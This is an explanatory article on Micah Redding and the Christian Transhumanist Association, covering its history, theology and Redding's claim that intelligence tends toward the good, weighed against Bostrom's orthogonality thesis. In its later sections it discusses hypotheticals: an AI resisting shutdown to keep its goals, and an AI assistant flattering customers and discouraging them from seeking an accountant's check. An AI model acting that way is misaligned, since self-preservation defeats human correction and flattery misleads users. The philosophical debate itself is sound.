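# Micah Redding and the Christian Transhumanist Association on artificial intelligence

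## The association: its founding, leaders and activities

Micah Redding is an American software developer and writer who leads the Christian Transhumanist Association (CTA), a small non-profit in Nashville, Tennessee. Its members hold that Christians can use science and technology to take part in God's work in the world. They discuss artificial intelligence as one such technology, along with life extension, genetic engineering, brain implants and space travel.

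Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and death. Christian transhumanists add that doing so can be part of following Christ. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of any human in nearly every field. Alignment means getting an AI system to have and act on the goals and values that its makers, or people generally, would want.

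### Founding

Redding grew up as the son of a Church of Christ preacher and spent eight years as a rock musician. His profile at AI and Faith, *Micah Redding*, lists a degree in computer science and a master's in philosophy, science and religion from the University of Edinburgh. He joined AI and Faith, an interfaith network, as an adviser in November 2023, and he also advises the Transhumanist Party in the United States. The CTA board's notice introducing him to members, *Executive Director*, focused on his work with software start-ups and the conversations he had organised in Nashville between Christians, atheists, Buddhists, Baha'is and Muslims.

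Redding's public work on transhumanism is older than the association. In April 2012 he spoke to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, a larger group that had been running since about 2006. In the talk, *Transhumanism and the Christian Story* (2012), he traced a line from Christianity through humanism to transhumanism, and compared each movement to an expedition that its parent culture sends out to explore ideas it cannot develop by itself. He also wrote an essay that year, "Christianity is Transhumanism". According to a later CTA press release, *Faith, Technology and the Future* (2018), the essay circulated widely among transhumanists.

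In June 2013 he posted a sign-up form for anyone who wanted to form a Christian transhumanist association, and on July 7 he issued a public call for interest. (The association's wiki dates the call to June 7.) Giulio Prisco, a writer well known among transhumanists, publicised it, and 24 more people signed. They included Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon association, and Dorothy Deasy, later the CTA's first secretary. A discussion group opened that November, and its members discussed purposes and plans by email and video for several months.

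Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor, joined the discussion on March 29, 2014. Five days later the group decided to set up a task force, and on April 11 Redding, Benek and Deasy met by video to start the legal work. Tennessee recognised the association on May 15, 2014, with Redding as executive director, Benek as chair of the board, Deasy as secretary and Emily Redding as treasurer.

Benek remembers the beginning somewhat differently. In his *Letter from Our Board Chair*, written as he left the board in 2017, he recalled calling Redding to ask whether he wanted to found the CTA with him, and said he had wanted a visible alternative to secular transhumanism. The dates are consistent with both accounts. Redding had published his call, which named the association, more than eight months before Benek arrived, so the idea was not Benek's. But the group had spent those months talking, and it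 moved to incorporate within days of his joining. Benek also wrote that he had intended from the start for Redding to remain executive director indefinitely, as long as the board was satisfied with him.

The CTA gained members and money slowly. A month-long campaign in February 2015 brought in about 14 people, whom the CTA counts as its founding members. Its list of them has 13 names and a note that Benek, Deasy and Emily Redding also belong on it. The association applied for 501(c)(3) status, which exempts a charity from federal income tax, in January 2015 and received it that December. In October 2015 it announced its first major donation, $1,200 towards the Embrace infant warmer, a low-cost device that keeps newborns warm. It opened the Affirmation, its short statement of belief, for public signing on March 30, 2016.

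In July 2017, the CTA gained recognition from the secular side of the movement when Humanity+, the successor to the World Transhumanist Association, made it an official affiliate. The CTA described the list of affiliates as small in *CTA affiliates with Humanity+*. Other affiliates included the cryonics organisation Alcor, the anti-ageing SENS Research Foundation and the Mormon Transhumanist Association.

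### Board, officers and advisers

Anyone can join the CTA for free, which in practice means joining an email list. Paying members can vote, according to the association's joining page, *Join a community for better human futures*. In March 2015 the voting members elected a five-person advisory council to serve alongside the board. The two bodies merged in July 2016, and in March 2017 members elected a full board for the first time, filling eight seats. Board terms last three years, according to the *2018 Board Election Results* (2018), and three or four seats were up for election each March from 2018 to 2022. The association's history lists no later election, although it says that one new member joined the board and two former members returned in 2025.

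Micah Redding has been executive director since the association was incorporated, and he also became chair when Benek stepped down. Emily Redding has been treasurer throughout.

Of the eleven board members named in the minutes from autumn 2023, seven attended the September meeting (*2023-09 CTA Board Meeting Minutes*, 2023) and five the October one (*2023-10 CTA Board Meeting Minutes*, 2023). The notes show a volunteer group with more ideas than people to carry them out. It had made no progress on moderating the Facebook group. Other items included a possible monthly podcast, a possible joint conference with the Mormon association, a course and a confession of faith. Redding had been teaching a class on science and faith at his church, which wanted to expand it. He found that the material worked when he framed it as worship. Omar Reyes, a board member with a background in ministry, had noticed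 that evangelicals grow wary when transhumanist ideas take them outside their comfort zones.

The CTA also has an Academic Advisory Council. When it announced the council, in *Announcing the Academic Advisory Council*, the association said the members would inform its growth and connect it with the academic world. There are seven of them, with biographies on the page *Academic Advisory Council*:

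- Ron Cole-Turner, a theologian and ethicist who has edited and written books on transhumanism and cloning
- Jay Gary, a professor of strategic foresight
- James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist who ran the World Transhumanist Association from 2004 to 2006
- Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion at East Carolina University
- Ted Peters, a Lutheran systematic theologian
- J. Jeanine Thweatt, author of *Cyborg Selves*, a theological study of the posthuman
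- Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, whose book *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) drew Redding and other early members to the subject

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the council does. Mercer, at least, has stayed involved. His East Carolina University profile, *Christian Transhumanist Association academic adviser*, dates his service to 2024 and mentions advice on programmes, policies and future plans.

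In March 2026 the association's page *The Leadership Team* listed ten people. Redding was president, Jonathan Gunnell vice-president and Emily Hogan Redding treasurer. The other seven were Omar Reyes, Lincoln Cannon, Mark Russell, Caleb Strom, Ryan Hogan, Dustin Ashley and Timothy Langer. No later change is known. Three of them (Redding, Cannon and Hogan) had signed the original call in 2013.

This list does not match the table of officers in the association's history, which ends Cannon's time on the board in 2022. The table is probably wrong. The same history records that members re-elected Cannon in March 2022, which would have given him a term to 2025. He also attended both of the 2023 meetings. The table also ends Mark Russell's time on the board in 2022, a year after he won a new term. It still lists Lorenzo Barberis Canonico and MacKenzie Fisher as current board members, but neither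 is on the leadership page.

The biographies give some idea of the expertise behind the association's statements on AI. Gunnell is an Australian construction engineer who says he is keen for Christianity to influence how AI is governed. Russell is an entrepreneur who was writing a book in praise of "the coming AI abundance" in 2018. Strom, a doctoral student in planetary science, has coached students in giving seminars on faith and technology, including AI. Cannon runs technology companies. None of the biographies mentions research on AI or alignment. The board members closest to the field seem to have been Barberis Canonico, whose doctoral work touched on machine learning, and Elias Kruger, a data scientist at Wells Fargo who left the board in 2024.

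### Conferences, podcast and retreat

The CTA held its first conference on August 25, 2018, at Lipscomb University, a Church of Christ school in Nashville. Admission cost $50. The keynote speaker, Aubrey de Grey, an agnostic who works on reversing ageing, told the audience that not trying to defeat ageing would be "a cardinal sin". Religion News Service, in *Should we live to be 500?* (2018), put attendance at about 130.

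AI was a small part of the day. The programme, *Faith, Technology & The Future*, included a talk by Scott Hawley, a physicist at Belmont University, on AI systems as public servants, and a set by the folk musician Derek Webb from *CTRL*, a concept album about AI. A panel also discussed whether the rich would leave everyone else behind. Cheyenne Medders, a Nashville musician who attended, told Religion News Service that as humans and AI grow smarter they will converge on truth, and that truth is of God. Medders came to the conference through the association's online discussions and held no office in it, but the remark is close to the argument Redding has since made at length.

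The second conference was also held at Lipscomb, on October 19, 2019. The keynote speakers were Mike McHargue, a podcaster known as Science Mike who lost and regained his faith, and Liz Parrish, who had arranged her own treatment with an experimental gene therapy against ageing. The programme, *Science, Faith, Future*, had rather more on AI than the first conference. Andreas Mourelatos, a student of Hawley's, compared the ethical principles for AI published by at least 60 companies, governments and institutes, and called them "AI creeds". Michael Paulus, a founding member of AI and Faith, spoke about digital identity. Kruger and Barberis Canonico were also on the programme, and both joined the board within two years. The association's history mentions no later conference.

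*The Christian Transhumanist Podcast* has probably brought Redding's conversations to more people than either event. The association's episode list begins in July 2015, with Redding and Amy Gaskin, a later board member, asking what transhumanism is, and it reached 53 episodes in August 2026. The guests are well known for such a small organization. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer, appeared in June 2016 to talk about AI and technological change. David Deutsch, the physicist who pioneered quantum computing, appeared in July 2017, and N. T. Wright, the New Testament scholar, in May 2018. Other guests have included the economist Robin Hanson and the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe.

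Of the 53 episodes, 43 came out in the first three years. Two more appeared in August 2020, but none followed until April 2025. The latest six were all released on August 5, 2026. One is an interview with Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a brain implant from the company Neuralink, who talks about his Christian faith.

Besides the podcast, the association has a blog, a Substack newsletter, a Facebook group and a Discord server, among other channels it lists under *Connect*. Members write for the blog in their own names. At least one post under *News & Announcements about the CTA*, on political polarisation, opens with a warning that its opinions are personal and that other members may not share them. The same caution applies to much of what people in the CTA have written about AI.

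Redding has also kept up his connection with the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Its profile of him, *Micah Redding*, includes a talk on "playing God". In another talk, *Spirituality and Superorganisms*, he suggested that the best way to fight malevolent superorganisms (large collective agents made up of many people) may be to cultivate benevolent ones, such as Paul's "body of Christ".

The association announced *The First Christian Transhumanist Retreat* for October 16–18, 2026, with fewer talks and more time at the table than at its earlier gatherings. The venue was a 300-acre wooded property at Nunnelly, Tennessee, about an hour west of Nashville. The private rooms sold out in advance. A bed in a shared room cost $175, with scholarships for those who needed them. The planned topics ranged from the simulation hypothesis to a "transhumanism your grandmother can use", and one session was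 meant to find a way "between the AI apocalypses" towards AI as a blessing rather than a curse. The board had earlier tried to arrange a retreat for October or November 2023 and had got as far as dates and a cost, but that plan presumably fell through, since the 2026 event was billed as the first.

### Size and reach

There seems to be no current public figure for the CTA's membership, its budget or the readership of its Substack. The available figures are old or partial, and all are small. The association began with about 14 paying members. In his August 2015 Motherboard essay, *Why I Became a Christian Transhumanist*, Redding wrote that the Mormon association had more than 500 members and that his own was "newer and smaller". The 2018 conference drew about 130 people. The financial figures are the $1,200 gift of 2015 and the estimate for the abandoned retreat of $3,000 for lodging and $1,000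 for food.

The association has received much more press attention than these numbers would suggest. Its own list of coverage includes the BBC, *Christianity Today*, *Slate*, *The Boston Globe* and *The Daily Beast*. Some of the coverage is brief; the BBC, for example, gave Christian transhumanism about two minutes of a programme on immortality. Most of the dated items are from 2017 to 2019, and the latest, an interview with Gunnell, is from July 2022. Journalists seem to have been interested mainly in the oddity of combining Christianity with transhumanism, which Redding has been happy to play up. In 2018 he told Religion News Service, "If we're not making you a little uncomfortable, we're probably not doing our job."

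He also said at the time that the association met resistance from secular transhumanists, who did not regard him as a viable member of their community, and from Christians who thought it was ushering in the Antichrist. Russell Moore, who then led the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, objected that a Christian transhumanist society made as much sense as "a carnivorous vegan society". He argued that the Bible leaves no place for trying to transcend humanity, because it begins with humanity made in God's image and goes on to God becoming human.

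## Why the association sees technology as part of Christian work

The nearest thing the CTA has to a creed is *The Christian Transhumanist Affirmation*. Redding drafted it over several months with the board and the members' council, and they consulted pastors, academics and lay people. When he announced it, in a post also called *The Christian Transhumanist Affirmation*, he described it as "a living document" and said the association was not aiming for "legalistic agreement". In paraphrase, its five points are:

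1. God is transforming and renewing creation, including humanity, and Christ calls people to join in by working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice and death. This is the most demanding point, because signatories accept death as something to work against. It leaves open how far human work can get.
2. Members seek growth in every part of human life (spiritual, physical, emotional and mental), for individuals and for whole societies. There is no guidance for cases where one kind of growth costs another.
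3. Science and technology express a God-given impulse to explore, and follow from humanity's likeness to God. Signatories give technology a religious origin here, but they don't have to approve of any particular invention.
4. Jesus' commands to love God and one's neighbour guide members. It is the only ethical test in the statement, and people who accept it could still disagree about, say, editing the genes of an embryo.
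5. Deliberate use of technology, together with following Christ, can help people grow into their identity as humans in God's image. Technology is not enough by itself, but what it contributes is left unexplained.

The Affirmation contains nothing about the Trinity, the resurrection or the authority of the Bible. It also names no technology, so readers can infer very little about a signer's views on AI.

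### From Genesis to the renewal of the world

The association explains its reasons more fully in *Transformative Theology*, starting from the first chapter of Genesis, where God creates the world and then makes humans in his own image. The CTA reasons that if God is a creator, then creating must be part of how humans resemble him. In an interview with the theologian Ted Peters, published in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* (2023), Redding called this "creative and relational", by which he meant that humans have a responsibility towards the rest of creation as well as an ability to change it. His example was that humans are the only species on the planet that can deflect a killer asteroid, which he thinks is the sort of thing Genesis says they are here to do.

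The CTA next cites what it calls the creation mandate, the command in Genesis to fill the earth and care for it. It treats Adam's naming of the animals as science in its simplest form, and human cultivation of living things as technology. It then turns to Noah. God has him build the ark, the largest piece of technology the ancient world could imagine, to save animal life, and repeats the mandate after the flood.

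Noah is a good example of God working through something a person built, but a weaker example of invention in general, since he builds to God's instructions. In this argument, the association does not discuss the Tower of Babel, a large building project in Genesis that God stops. The texts support the idea that making things is part of human nature, but they don't show which projects God would approve of.

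The CTA bases its view of technology on Christ's mission. Dorothy Deasy, its first secretary, told Redding for his Motherboard essay that this mission was feeding, healing and teaching, and that new technologies extend the reach of all three. The association asks Christians to devote their careers to useful technology with the same humility and love, and to reject consumerism. Its clearest practical example is the infant warmer it funded in 2015. In *Exploring incarnation*, Waller (2016) described the device as a baby-sized sleeping bag that clinics in India had used, and reported Redding's view that supporting it showed what the association was for.

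Finally, the CTA concludes that Christians should work to improve this world and not merely wait for a better one. It bases this on Paul's statement that creation itself will be freed from its "bondage to decay", and on the Lord's Prayer, in which Christians ask for God's will to be done on earth. It blames "escapist" theologies for, among other things, a willingness to sacrifice the environment.

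These steps easily support using an infant warmer, which hardly any Christian would oppose. They are much less helpful for judging a brain implant or a superintelligence, where people usually disagree about whether the technology would heal people or harm them.

### Three objections from other Christians

In its working notes, *Theological Mission*, the CTA lists three objections it often meets. It doesn't answer them one by one there, but its other writings contain answers.

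The CTA expects a transformed future because the Bible promises renewal. It cites Jesus on "the renewal of all things" and Peter, in the book of Acts, on the restoration of all things. This is its reply to the objection that God might end the human experiment abruptly or prevent people from ever leaving the planet. The passages reasonably support the belief that God means to restore this world rather than discard it, but they don't give good reason to expect the change before Christ returns, because Peter is talking about his return.

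Redding answered Peters by saying that Christians have always used technology. Farming supplies the bread and wine of Communion, and Christians built hospitals and printed Bibles. He thinks the choice Christians face is whether to acknowledge this as part of their calling. That seems a fair reply to anyone who regards technology as foreign to the faith, though we can't infer from the printing press that God has a comparable use for gene editing.

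At the 2018 conference, Neal Locke, a Presbyterian pastor and then a board member, told an old sermon story, Religion News Service reported. A man on his roof in a flood refuses a truck, a boat and a helicopter because he trusts God to save him. He drowns, and in heaven God tells him that he sent all three. The story is a good answer to people who refuse help for pious reasons. But everyone already knows that helicopters work, so it doesn't explain why we should expect human effort to succeed when the outcome is in doubt. Redding had given a fuller answer in 2013.

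### "A Better Apocalypse"

Redding gave the talk on April 5, 2013, at the Mormon Transhumanist Association's conference at the Salt Lake City Public Library, two months before he posted the sign-up form for a Christian association. The preliminary schedule from the Mormon Transhumanist Association (2013) listed his talk at 4:40 p.m., and the Mormon association's April 4 notice confirmed the conference for the next day. The video page is dated April 13, presumably the day the recording was posted.

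*A Better Apocalypse* (Redding, 2013) begins with Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster who predicted that the world would end on May 21, 2011. Thousands of people believed him, and some gave up their jobs or homes to spread the warning. Redding recalled spending that day under a steel roof in a violent storm, with some people around him joking and others a little nervous.

Such predictions bothered Redding because they failed and because they had no connection with history. No political, economic or ecological change led up to Camping's date. The date was arbitrary, and nothing that people had made could last beyond it. Redding argued that believers who think this way lose interest in art, science and technology, since God apparently has no interest in them either, and leave the world to secular people.

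Redding reads the Hebrew prophets as having a different idea of apocalypse, in which truth, justice and freedom are a rising tide. An empire could wall it out for a while, but the harder it resisted, the more violently it would collapse. The model was the Exodus, in which Pharaoh uses all his power to hold on to his slaves and loses them. When later prophets wrote of falling stars and a darkened sun, they were telling people that the current empire was another Egypt. On this view, history has many apocalypses, and at each one at least a few people have to stand up for the truth. Redding gave Martin Luther King Jr. as a modern example of someone who did.

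The contrast is probably too simple. Redding cited the theologian and physician Albert Schweitzer on Christianity's long history of disappointed hopes for the end of the world. But Schweitzer also thought that Jesus himself had expected the end soon. If he was right, Camping's kind of expectation has roots in the Bible too.

A member of the audience then asked Redding to apply the two outlooks to the technological singularity, the point at which accelerating technology, and AI in particular, would change life beyond prediction. He said the bad version is a final moment when everything is perfect and done for us. He distrusted talk of a finished utopia and preferred to speak of continuing growth. The better version treats the singularity as a crisis that forces people to make choices. Companies and governments that refused to acknowledge the changes around them would fail as a result.

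Redding was briefly answering an unexpected question, but his answer changed the argument. In it, companies and governments fall because they ignore change, not because they resist justice as Pharaoh did, and change need not be just. He would need a further argument to connect ignoring change with resisting justice, and his later case that intelligence tends toward the good may be an attempt at one.

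By hope, he means in the talk that people can act bravely in what looks like a lost cause because their efforts will not be wasted, and that they need to act because history depends on what people do. This hope gives them a reason to take part, and it allows for a great deal going wrong. Jonathan Gunnell, now the CTA's vice-president, said in the Motherboard essay that without values such as compassion and self-sacrifice he could see the singularity "degenerating into civil war".

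Still, this view involves some forecasting. Redding described justice as "always rising", and the CTA says that Scripture calls people to hope for continued improvement in the world. He assumes that the long-run direction is good, though he gives no date and no guarantee for any particular crisis. Someone who doubted that assumption would have less reason to share his confidence that no effort is wasted.

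### Moore on death

Russell Moore, who made the comparison with a carnivorous vegan society, told Religion News Service that he generally thinks technology is a good thing and does not want to be an alarmist. He recalled that some Christians in the 1980s had linked supermarket scanners to the mark of the beast. But he objects to the idea of transcending death through technology. Scripture explains how to transcend death, he said, and "it's not through our own technological prowess."

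Redding has partly answered this, though not in direct reply to Moore. In a television interview quoted in Ashcraft's *‘Christian transhumanist’ engages scientists about the future*, he said that he did not want humans to become God and did not think these technologies would make anyone immortal. He wanted people to live longer and healthier lives, and he pointed to the many hospitals named after saints as evidence that Christians have long wanted the same. Lincoln Cannon, then on the CTA board, answered a similar charge of contradiction from the writer Wesley Smith in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Wesley Smith Still Lies About Transhumanism* (2022). In Cannon's view, transhumanism neither requires God nor rules him out, and many transhumanists believe in him.

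*Humanity 2.0?* (2025) is a discussion paper from ISCAST, an Australian body that promotes conversation between Christianity and science. In his chapter, Gunnell responds to the worry that transhumanists are standing in God's place. He quotes Jesus' saying that whoever is not against us is for us, and argues that Christians should not discourage people who are trying to heal others. This is a reason to cooperate with secular transhumanists, but it doesn't address Moore's point about who defeats death.

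If Christian transhumanism means medicine and longer lives, the contradiction disappears and Moore has little to object to. But the Christian Transhumanist Association also counts among its forerunners Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who imagined that science would one day bring humanity's ancestors back to life. Moore's objection does apply to that hope. The Affirmation lists death among the things to work against, which is compatible with both Redding's modest position and Fedorov's.

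### Winyard on doctrine

David Winyard, an engineer with a doctorate on Christianity and transhumanism, dislikes this breadth more than anything else about the association. He wrote *Transhumanism* (Winyard, 2020) for the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in science whose members accept the Apostles' and Nicene creeds. He accepted much of the CTA's case, agreeing that science shows God's greatness and that technology lets people love their neighbours by relieving pain. But he had worked as an engineer for years on that basis without thinking of himself as a transhumanist, and he found nothing in the first four points that ordinary Christians don't already believe.

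That left the fifth, which then spoke of becoming "more human". Winyard reported that no CTA member he asked could explain the phrase, and he tried two explanations himself. Perhaps people became less human in the Fall, when sin entered the world, in which case repentance and the Holy Spirit restore them, not technology. Or perhaps becoming more human means gaining new abilities, in which case Christians have been doing so for centuries and nearly everyone is a transhumanist. He also complained that the association had no statement of faith, put creativity first among the virtues and played down sin.

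David Winyard, a critic of the association, knew it well. His dissertation, *Transhumanism-Christianity Diplomacy* (2016), examined the group in some depth and already criticised its "theological minimalism". His slides for a later talk, *Christianity, Transhumanism, and Techno-Syncretism* (2018), record that he presented on the CTA with Redding and Benek in 2015. The association's history also lists a David Winyard among its founding members of February 2015. He is almost certainly the same man, though no source says so outright.

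The CTA defends its minimalism by saying that it is an association, not a denomination, and looks for themes on which Christians can agree. It has also given "more human" some content. *Transformative Theology* presents Christ as the image of God, who shows what people are meant to become, so growing more human would mean growing more like him. This improves on a slogan, though Winyard could still ask what technology adds to it.

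Gunnell's chapter contains a possible answer, although he does not direct it at Winyard. He says that Francis Bacon, the early theorist of scientific method, believed Christ repairs humanity's spiritual condition, while knowledge and technology can partly repair humanity's damaged relationship with the rest of creation. If the Fall did both kinds of damage, technology still has a role under Winyard's first explanation. Gunnell also denies that his approach plays down sin, saying that it aims to change believers as well as acquit them.

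The wording of point five has changed since Winyard wrote. In the *Christian Transhumanist Affirmation (2016)*, technology and following Christ "will empower us to become more human". In the current text they "can empower us to grow into our identity" as humans in God's image. The change from "will" to "can" makes the claim less certain, and the new phrase avoids suggesting that some people are less human than others. The revision does not explain what technology contributes or add any doctrine.

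It is unclear whether Winyard prompted the change. The association does not seem to have explained it, and Redding had said from the start that the text would evolve. The date of the change is also uncertain. Winyard consulted the website in April 2019, and Peters was still quoting "more human" in July 2023, though he may have been working from an older copy. Peters liked the old phrase because it was not "posthuman".

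The fullest response to the complaint about doctrine comes from Strom, a board member. *A Christian Transhumanist Confession* affirms the Trinity of the Nicene Creed and describes humans as a mixture of God's image and a sinful inheritance. Because sin can corrupt even well-meant uses of technology, Strom writes, technology "is not a source of salvation". Moore and Winyard could both accept that sentence. But the confession is Strom's own, and adopting it would be awkward for the association because, as Winyard wrote in 2020, many CTA members were Mormons, who cannot assent to the Nicene Creed.

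## Redding's argument that intelligence tends toward the good

In 2013 Redding assumed that justice rises in the long run, but he gave no reason to think that more intelligence would help. He offered one in *Playing God*, a short talk for the Mormon Transhumanist Association on April 13, 2024. Redding (2024) argued that Catholic and Orthodox theology rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Much of the worry about advanced AI depends on that thesis.

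### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like that than one with human values.

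Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner, which is what matters for predicting what the man will do.

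The thesis has limits. A very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also claims only that combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that they are all equally likely or that anyone knows how to give an AI the goal they want. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in the physical world as well as in theory.

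If Bostrom is right, developers can't rely on an AI to become kinder as it becomes more capable. An AI with a bad goal would get better at reaching it. He adds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and keeping their final goals unchanged. The sand-counting AI might therefore resist a shutdown without any ill will towards the people attempting it.

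### Whether a rational mind seeks the good

Redding started by comparing the Trinity with the Hindu Trimurti, in which Brahma creates, Vishnu preserves and Shiva destroys. The Trimurti looked to him like a religious version of the orthogonality thesis, though he admitted that his knowledge of Hinduism came from Wikipedia. He said that Christian theologians, by contrast, insist that Father, Son and Spirit share in every action. From this he drew the talk's central claim, that "intelligence itself is alignment."

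The Trinity is a weak starting point for this argument. In Christian doctrine, Father, Son and Spirit are one God with one will, so they could hardly work against each other. Separate minds have separate wills, and we can't infer from the doctrine whether those would agree.

Redding took a better argument from David Bentley Hart, an Orthodox theologian. In the passage Redding read out, Hart says that the better a rational will knows the good, and the freer it is from whatever distorts reason, the more it will long for the good. Hart applies this to every rational being because he thinks no will would act without some underlying desire for the good. In his view, someone who does wrong has mistaken a lesser good for a greater one. The idea fits the association's belief that humans bear the image of God.

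Redding also cited Dante, whose *Divine Comedy* contains the word from which "transhumanism" derives. As Dante rises towards God, he finds all beings converging on a single point, and at the end love turns his desire and will like a wheel. Redding takes this to mean that Dante comes to want the good by coming to know it. But a few lines earlier, Dante writes that his own wings were not equal to the final vision, and that he reached it only when a flash of light struck his mind. The vision is a gift from God that Dante would not have reached through greater intelligence.

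Even if Hart is right about rational beings, it is unclear whether a trained AI is one. Developers train an AI to predict text and earn rewards, and a badly chosen reward may distort its reasoning more than free it. Hart has long argued that computers do not think. On his view, an AI would have no rational will to long for anything, though it might still plan well enough to do serious damage. Redding could fairly reply that Hart's account would apply to any machine that did reason in the full sense, whatever it was made of, but this offers no reassurance about a machine that only plans well.

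Another question is whether knowing what is good makes anyone want it. Bostrom cites the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move people to act without some desire. Bostrom suggests that even if Hume is wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. Or it might be extremely intelligent but never form those beliefs, because it lacks some faculty that full moral understanding requires.

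*The domain of orthogonality* objects that Bostrom concedes too little here. If moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, many of the minds on his graph could not exist. This is the most promising argument for Redding, since it is hard to imagine a mind that understands nearly everything about the world except morality. Still, a skilled con artist understands honesty and trust very well, and uses that understanding to rob people. Hart would presumably say that the con artist doesn't know the good for what it is. But if nobody counts as knowing the good until they want it, the claim that knowing the good motivates people is true largely by definition, and we would have to look at an AI's conduct to find out whether it had the right kind of knowledge.

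One of the CTA's own academic advisers, Ted Peters, in effect sides with Bostrom on this point. He writes in *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* that intelligence alone has "no built-in moral compass". He says Christian spirituality ranks love higher because it turns people towards God, their neighbour and the common good. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love* (2019), he makes the same case for agape, or self-giving love, and warns that the transhumanist vision of superintelligence resembles a false messiah. He still says we should be grateful for any benefits of the technology, and in a note to the first article he advises theologians to board the transhumanist train but to get off it at some point.

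Redding's best answer to Peters is that he wants love too. He ended the talk by asking people to engage AI in relationships of "reason and communication and love and trust". He could also agree with Hart that a mind without love has not understood the world properly and so falls short as a mind. But if an AI needs people to bring love to it, intelligence alone is not enough, as Peters said. Peters's position is also safer for anyone building AI, because it gives them a reason to check for love, which Redding's premise would let them assume.

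### Satan as a parasite

Redding anticipated the obvious Christian objection that Satan rebelled, even though in some accounts he had been second only to God. If intelligence is alignment, his rebellion should have been impossible.

Redding answered that Satan is more like an animal, a virus or a parasite, and is not a superintelligence. According to Redding, the New Testament scholar N. T. Wright calls Satan a sub-personal force, and the Catholic thinker René Girard wrote that Satan has no real being and lives as a parasite on humanity. On this account, people picture Satan as a person because he takes on the features of the people he preys on. Redding also pointed to the bottom of Dante's hell, where Satan chews on sinners while stuck in ice that his own beating wings keep frozen. Redding described him as a psychotic being caught in a mindless loop.

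Redding called this a kind of consensus answer among people who have thought about the problem. It is a real strand of Christian thought, but the consensus is mostly against it. The Catechism of the Catholic Church describes Satan as a fallen angel whom God created good, and says that angels are personal beings with intelligence and will. Thomas Aquinas held that the fallen angels kept all their natural knowledge. Dante's support for the idea is also doubtful, because elsewhere in his hell a demon who comes for the soul of Guido da Montefeltro refutes Guido's excuse and tells him that perhaps he hadn't realised the demon was a logician.

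Redding could modify the argument by drawing on Aquinas, who thought the fallen angels had entirely lost the kind of knowledge that produces love of God. Redding could then say that Satan lacks something essential to a perfect mind, and that evil is parasitic because it can only misuse abilities that were good to begin with. This version is much closer to the tradition. But Satan would still keep his whole natural intellect and turn it against God, which is almost exactly what Bostrom says is possible.

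The parasite model is a large concession in any case, because it means an AI could be dangerous without being truly intelligent. Viruses kill people without being clever, and Redding's parasite can also use the cleverness of its hosts. If an AI learned persuasion and programming from human writing and used both for something destructive, Redding could deny that it was truly intelligent and Bostrom would call it highly intelligent, but the danger would be the same.

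One could defend Redding's argument by pointing out that parasites sometimes limit the harm they do, since they depend on their hosts to survive. But a disease can kill its host and still spread if it infects another first, and an AI that could run its own computers and power supply would not need a host for long.

### From genes to AI assistants

Redding next looked in biology for the same division between mind and parasite. He joked that in *The Selfish Gene* Richard Dawkins had, despite his best efforts, written the sourcebook of Christian theology for the twenty-first century. He was interested in how Dawkins separates the genes of a body from those of a parasite by how they reach future generations.

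The genes in an animal's body mostly reach the next generation together, through its eggs or sperm, so whatever helps the animal reproduce helps nearly all of them. Over many generations, selection therefore favours genes that work well together. A parasite that passes from host to host can spread its genes even if the host never has offspring, so selection may favour parasite genes that harm the host.

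Dawkins also coined the word "meme" for an idea that copies itself from mind to mind. Redding took the next step in his argument from the physicist David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*. In Redding's account, Deutsch says that ideas can last in only two ways. People may examine an idea and keep it because it seems true, useful or beautiful, or the idea may spread by disabling their ability to examine it. Ideas of each kind come to support others like them. For example, a habit of welcoming criticism helps other sound ideas, while a ban on questions protects other ideas that could not survive questioning.

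Redding concluded that developers should bring an AI into the kind of communication in which good ideas last, rather than hard-code drives into it. He argued that hard-coded drives would "just be mutated away over a few generations".

Suppose two AI assistants answer tax questions for small businesses. Customers keep the first because they check its answers against the tax rules and find them right, and they keep the second because it tells them how shrewd they are. Redding's distinction implies that the first will do better as checking gets easier, so its later versions should cite more sources, and customers should value it more as they learn about tax. The second does better when customers check less, so its later versions should give more praise and fewer sources, and may start to discourage customers from asking an accountant for a second opinion.

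This prediction is useful, and accepting it requires no theology. But it leaves open which assistant will sell better. The flatterer could easily win, because people enjoy praise and checking answers takes work. Customers can also reward the first assistant only for what they are able to check. Once its answers are too complicated for them, they will be keeping it for answers that look right, and the two products will be harder to tell apart. Criticism can also remove the assistant's errors about tax without making it care about anyone, and correct tax advice is just as helpful to a customer who is hiding stolen money.

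Dawkins's half of the argument has a similar gap. A tiger's genes cooperate with one another because they share a route into the future, but the tiger they build still kills deer. The comparison would help Redding's argument only if people and AI systems also shared a route, so that neither could flourish without the other. Redding presumably hopes relationships of trust will achieve this, but he did not explain what would keep an AI in such a relationship once it could manage without people.

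His remark about mutation is too strong as well. Hunger and fear have lasted through millions of generations because animals without them left fewer offspring. Built-in drives tend to fade when nothing selects for them, and AI developers can select for whatever they like. Bostrom argues instead that a capable agent would usually have reason to protect its present goals from change, so a bad goal might be very hard to remove. Redding could more easily defend the claim that people can't write a rule for every situation, and that an AI which understands the reasons for a rule may cope better with new situations.

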